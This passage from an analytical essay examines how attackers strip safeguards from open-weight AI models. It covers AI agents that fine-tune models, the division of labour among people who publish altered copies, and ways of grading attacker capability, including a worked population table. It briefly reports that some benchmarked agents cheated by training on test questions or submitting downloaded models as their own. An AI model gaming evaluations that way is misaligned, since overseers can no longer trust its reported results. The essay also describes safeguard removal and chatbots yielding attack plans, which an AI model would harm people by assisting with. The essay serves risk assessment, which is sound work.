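Attackers may not need an altered copy of a model. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes tests in which US Government Accountability Office investigators got workable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

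These objections weaken any claim that reuse has already caused much harm, but the tiers still blur, because a tier is supposed to describe what an attacker could do. The lack of known cases is also only weakly reassuring, since nobody can monitor a model that runs on its user's own computer. However, reuse helps an attacker only if someone has already defeated the safeguard and shared the method.

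### Borrowing skill from an AI model

When no suitable tool or altered copy exists, an attacker might turn to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Changing weights mostly involves writing software and running experiments, so an agent that is good at both could modify them for someone who doesn't know how.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents train models without human help. Each agent got a small model that had been through only the first stage of training, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours to improve the model's score on a chosen test. The agents had to find their own data and write their own training code. In one run, an agent ran out of time on its first attempt at training, so it cut the amount of data, tried again and fixed a software error. It raised the model's score on a programming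 test from 0% to 37.3%. Using the agent cost $4.62, and renting the GPU cost up to about $30 per run.

Across four models and seven tests, the versions trained by the best agent averaged 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and the versions their developers had trained for general use averaged 51.1%. Showing the untrained models a few worked examples raised their average to 18.1%, only about 5 points below the best agent's result. Agents did better when they had one narrow goal. One trained a Google model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's own version scored 67%.

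Later agents seem considerably better. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score of one of the same small models from 4.5% to 36.5%. The developer's score was 44.8%, so the agent closed about 79% of the gap, compared with 36% for the best agent in the earlier study. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the newer one covers a single model and the older one is an average over four.

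Rank and colleagues tested harmless improvements, not tampering. Removing ordinary refusals probably resembles the narrow tasks at which agents did best, because the goal is specific and easy to score. Adding a difficult new ability is more like research, where the evidence is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave leading agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

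Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a similar division. In one regular test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Its average speed-up rose from threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also reports a 76% success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks, but still finds large gaps when Claude has to choose goals for itself.

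One experiment in the same article suggests that agents can do some research if people define the problem well. People chose the problem and the scoring, and Anthropic's agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, using about $18,000 of computing, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. These are Anthropic's reports about its own product, and the staff who use it are experts.

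None of these studies measured how well novices can alter weights with an agent's help. Rank and colleagues tested agents working alone, and a novice could do worse than the agent by giving it poor instructions, or better by noticing a mistake. A trial like Hong and colleagues' could measure this. Researchers might train an open-weight model to refuse harmless questions about gardening, recruit people who have never trained a model, and randomly decide who gets an agent.

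Novices would also have trouble checking an agent's work. Some of Rank and colleagues' agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. Someone with no machine-learning experience might not notice that a high score was false. But if the agent secretly downloaded an already altered copy of the model, a tamperer would probably still have what they wanted.

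The company behind a closed agent can make it refuse to help with tampering and can ban customers who keep trying, but it would have to distinguish tampering from ordinary fine-tuning, which involves much of the same work. An attacker could use an open-weight agent instead, but a small one may not be good enough. *AutoTrainess* (2026) tested smaller agent models, including one from Alibaba with 35 billion weights, and found their performance subpar. Larger open models do better. In *TrainExplorer*'s tests, a system using the open model GLM-5.2 brought a small model to 30.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol brought the same model to 36.5%.

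AI assistance seems likely to blur the lower tiers before the upper ones. AI can already do much of the engineering that separates a beginner from a competent engineer, but there is less evidence that it can replace the judgement of an expert facing a new safeguard.

### Groups with more skill than their members

The virologist who can't program and the engineer who knows no biology, from the earlier example, could work together. Suppose an evaluator scores each of them out of ten for modification skill and domain skill, and the engineer gets 9 and 1 while the virologist gets 1 and 9. If they can divide the work perfectly, the pair has 9 in both.

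People already divide the work of making and distributing altered models. 10a Labs found that only 24% of those who alter models also publish compressed copies. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them, which describes itself as a team, takes public requests for models. Other programmers build applications around the copies, and 110 of the application pages that 10a Labs found on GitHub mention the messaging service Telegram. Someone using an altered model through a chat service doesn't need to know how to run it.

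An organisation can also buy modification skill without employing anyone who has it. In one case, the buyer was a legal business that sells access to AI models. It commissioned an altered version of a Mistral model from someone already known for such work, and other people then published 73 repackaged copies.

Online communities can provide help with tampering for free. NPR describes a cybercrime forum user who wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user who recommended a tampering tool.

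Each person an attacker recruits might talk, inform the police or turn out to be an undercover officer. If each of five recruits independently has a 10% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Specialists must also understand each other well enough to work together.

But when one person publishes a copy and another downloads it, neither has to trust the other or know what the other intends. 10a Labs saw no sign of explicit coordination between those who altered models and those who repackaged them. The risk of exposure, a serious obstacle for a group that must create a new ability together, therefore hardly hinders people who can use published work.

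Loose cooperation of this kind is hard to grade under RAND's scheme, even though the scheme ranks groups. An OC3 operation has a team, a budget and a common aim. A hobbyist who alters a model, a stranger who compresses it and a criminal who uses it a year later don't form an operation. Each might rank at OC1, and adding up their resources would wrongly treat them as a team.

### Where skill and money still count

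Published tools mostly remove refusals, so they do little for someone whose chosen model lacks the necessary knowledge. Casper's estimate of a few thousand dollars covers fine-tuning to "sharpen" harmful abilities as well as to remove safeguards. That may be right for modest improvements, but OpenAI's researchers assumed a seven-figure computing budget when they tried to strengthen such abilities in gpt-oss, and still gained little in cybersecurity. Abilities that are hard to add could therefore still separate a well-funded team from an amateur, at least until the team publishes its model.

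Model size also separates attackers. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and technical expertise, so they expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Hosted services reduce this advantage. The company that commissioned the altered Mistral model sells access to it for $0.20 per million input tokens, so its customers don't need hardware that can run it. A provider could do the same with a much larger altered model, but it could also see what customers asked and refuse to serve them.

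*Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and that how readily it complies matters within that limit. Removing refusals changes only how readily the model complies, so an attacker who can use only a small model may get an answer to every question, but poor answers on subjects the model barely understands.

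The user must then decide whether the answer is right. An altered copy of Llama 3.1 8B gave Tech Against Terrorism's researchers 20 tactics for setting up a fake charity for a terrorist organisation and included no warning. A long, confidently worded list can contain bad advice, and an inexperienced user may not be able to tell. The group acknowledges that its test covers only what a model outputs, not whether anyone could use it.

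Acting on an answer may also take equipment, materials, practice and money. The novices in Hong and colleagues' study, for example, had models and a fully equipped laboratory, but few completed the core tasks. The obstacles are smaller for crimes committed entirely on a computer, such as fraud, because the model may be able to do part of the work.

Terrorism researchers disagree about how much AI has changed what attackers can do. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from CTC at West Point, argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. A ready-made altered model fits that description much better than retraining one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically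 and that the effects will build up gradually.

The more worrying account, in Homeland Security News Wire, draws on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram, who said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to help with weapons, tactics and security. The article doesn't mention altered weights. Former members' recollections can't establish how much the systems helped, but they suggest that established groups are likely to benefit. Boko Haram already had fighters, weapons and experience, so it could put advice into practice in ways a lone beginner could not.

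### What the strongest states gain

States near the top of the scale may gain the least from tampering, even though they would be the best at it. A government that can train a leading model of its own can leave out the safeguards. Altering a published model might save time, but it wouldn't give the government an ability it couldn't get otherwise.

The argument applies to very few states. An intelligence service could have excellent hackers, a large budget and an OC4 rank without access to a leading AI developer. An altered open-weight model might then be the best model it could run in secret. Open weights could also be useful to even the strongest states. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to study open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, which are harder to study directly because companies monitor their use.

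If this is right, the gain from tampering doesn't rise steadily with rank. It may be greatest for organisations in the middle, which have the people and equipment to act on a model's help but can't build a comparable model. A single ranking of attackers by overall capability can't show how much difference an altered model would make to each of them.

### Alternatives to one ladder

An evaluator could grade the modifier and the user separately. For example, the evaluator might report that removing a safeguard takes a proficient engineer a week, and that using the altered model for a particular harmful task requires a science graduate with a laptop. If someone publishes an altered copy, the modifier's grade no longer matters for people who can get that copy, but the user's grade stays the same. However, the user's grade depends on the task, so a model would need several user grades.

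Another possibility is to score the attack, grading discovery and repetition separately, as smartcard evaluators do. This accounts well for reuse but leaves out the user's domain skill.

Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement based on four factors, instead of a separate test for each: the attacker, the setting in which people run the model, what the model can do at its worst, and how well society could withstand the harm. Because releasing an open-weight model exposes it to every tier of attacker at once, they also suggest counting it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed model. They would assess it by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. This covers the possibility that such an attacker will share the altered model, but it could exaggerate the risk if the attacker keeps the model secret or if few other people can run it.

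A fourth approach describes a whole population of attackers rather than a representative one, as Sandberg and Nelson did for biological risk in 2020. The table applies this approach to one open-weight model and one harmful task, using invented numbers. It starts with groups of people who want to cause harm and assigns each group one probability of being able to alter the model and another of being able to use its answers.

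| Group | People | Can alter the model | Can use the answers | Expected attackers, no shared copy | Expected attackers, shared copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| Domain skill only | 50 | 2% | 40% | 0.4 | 20 |
| Modification skill only | 50 | 90% | 2% | 0.9 | 1 |
| Both skills | 2 | 90% | 50% | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1,102** | | | **2.3** | **32** |

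The figures in the column without a shared copy are the number of people multiplied by both chances, assuming the chances are independent within each group. In the last column, everyone has an altered copy, so the number of people is multiplied only by the chance of using the answers. People with modification skill make up 1.8 of the 2.3 expected attackers before anyone shares a copy, but people without that skill make up 30 of the 32 afterwards.

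Nobody has reliable figures for most of these cells, especially the number of people who want to cause harm. An estimate of 32 attackers would therefore look more precise than it could be. The calculation is more useful for identifying who gains from a shared copy. For a group of N people with a chance a of altering the model and a chance u of using its answers, the increase is

N × u × (1 − a).

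The increase is largest when many people could use the answers but couldn't alter the model. In this example, those are the 50 people with domain skill. They account for about two-thirds of the increase, although the group with neither skill is 20 times as large.
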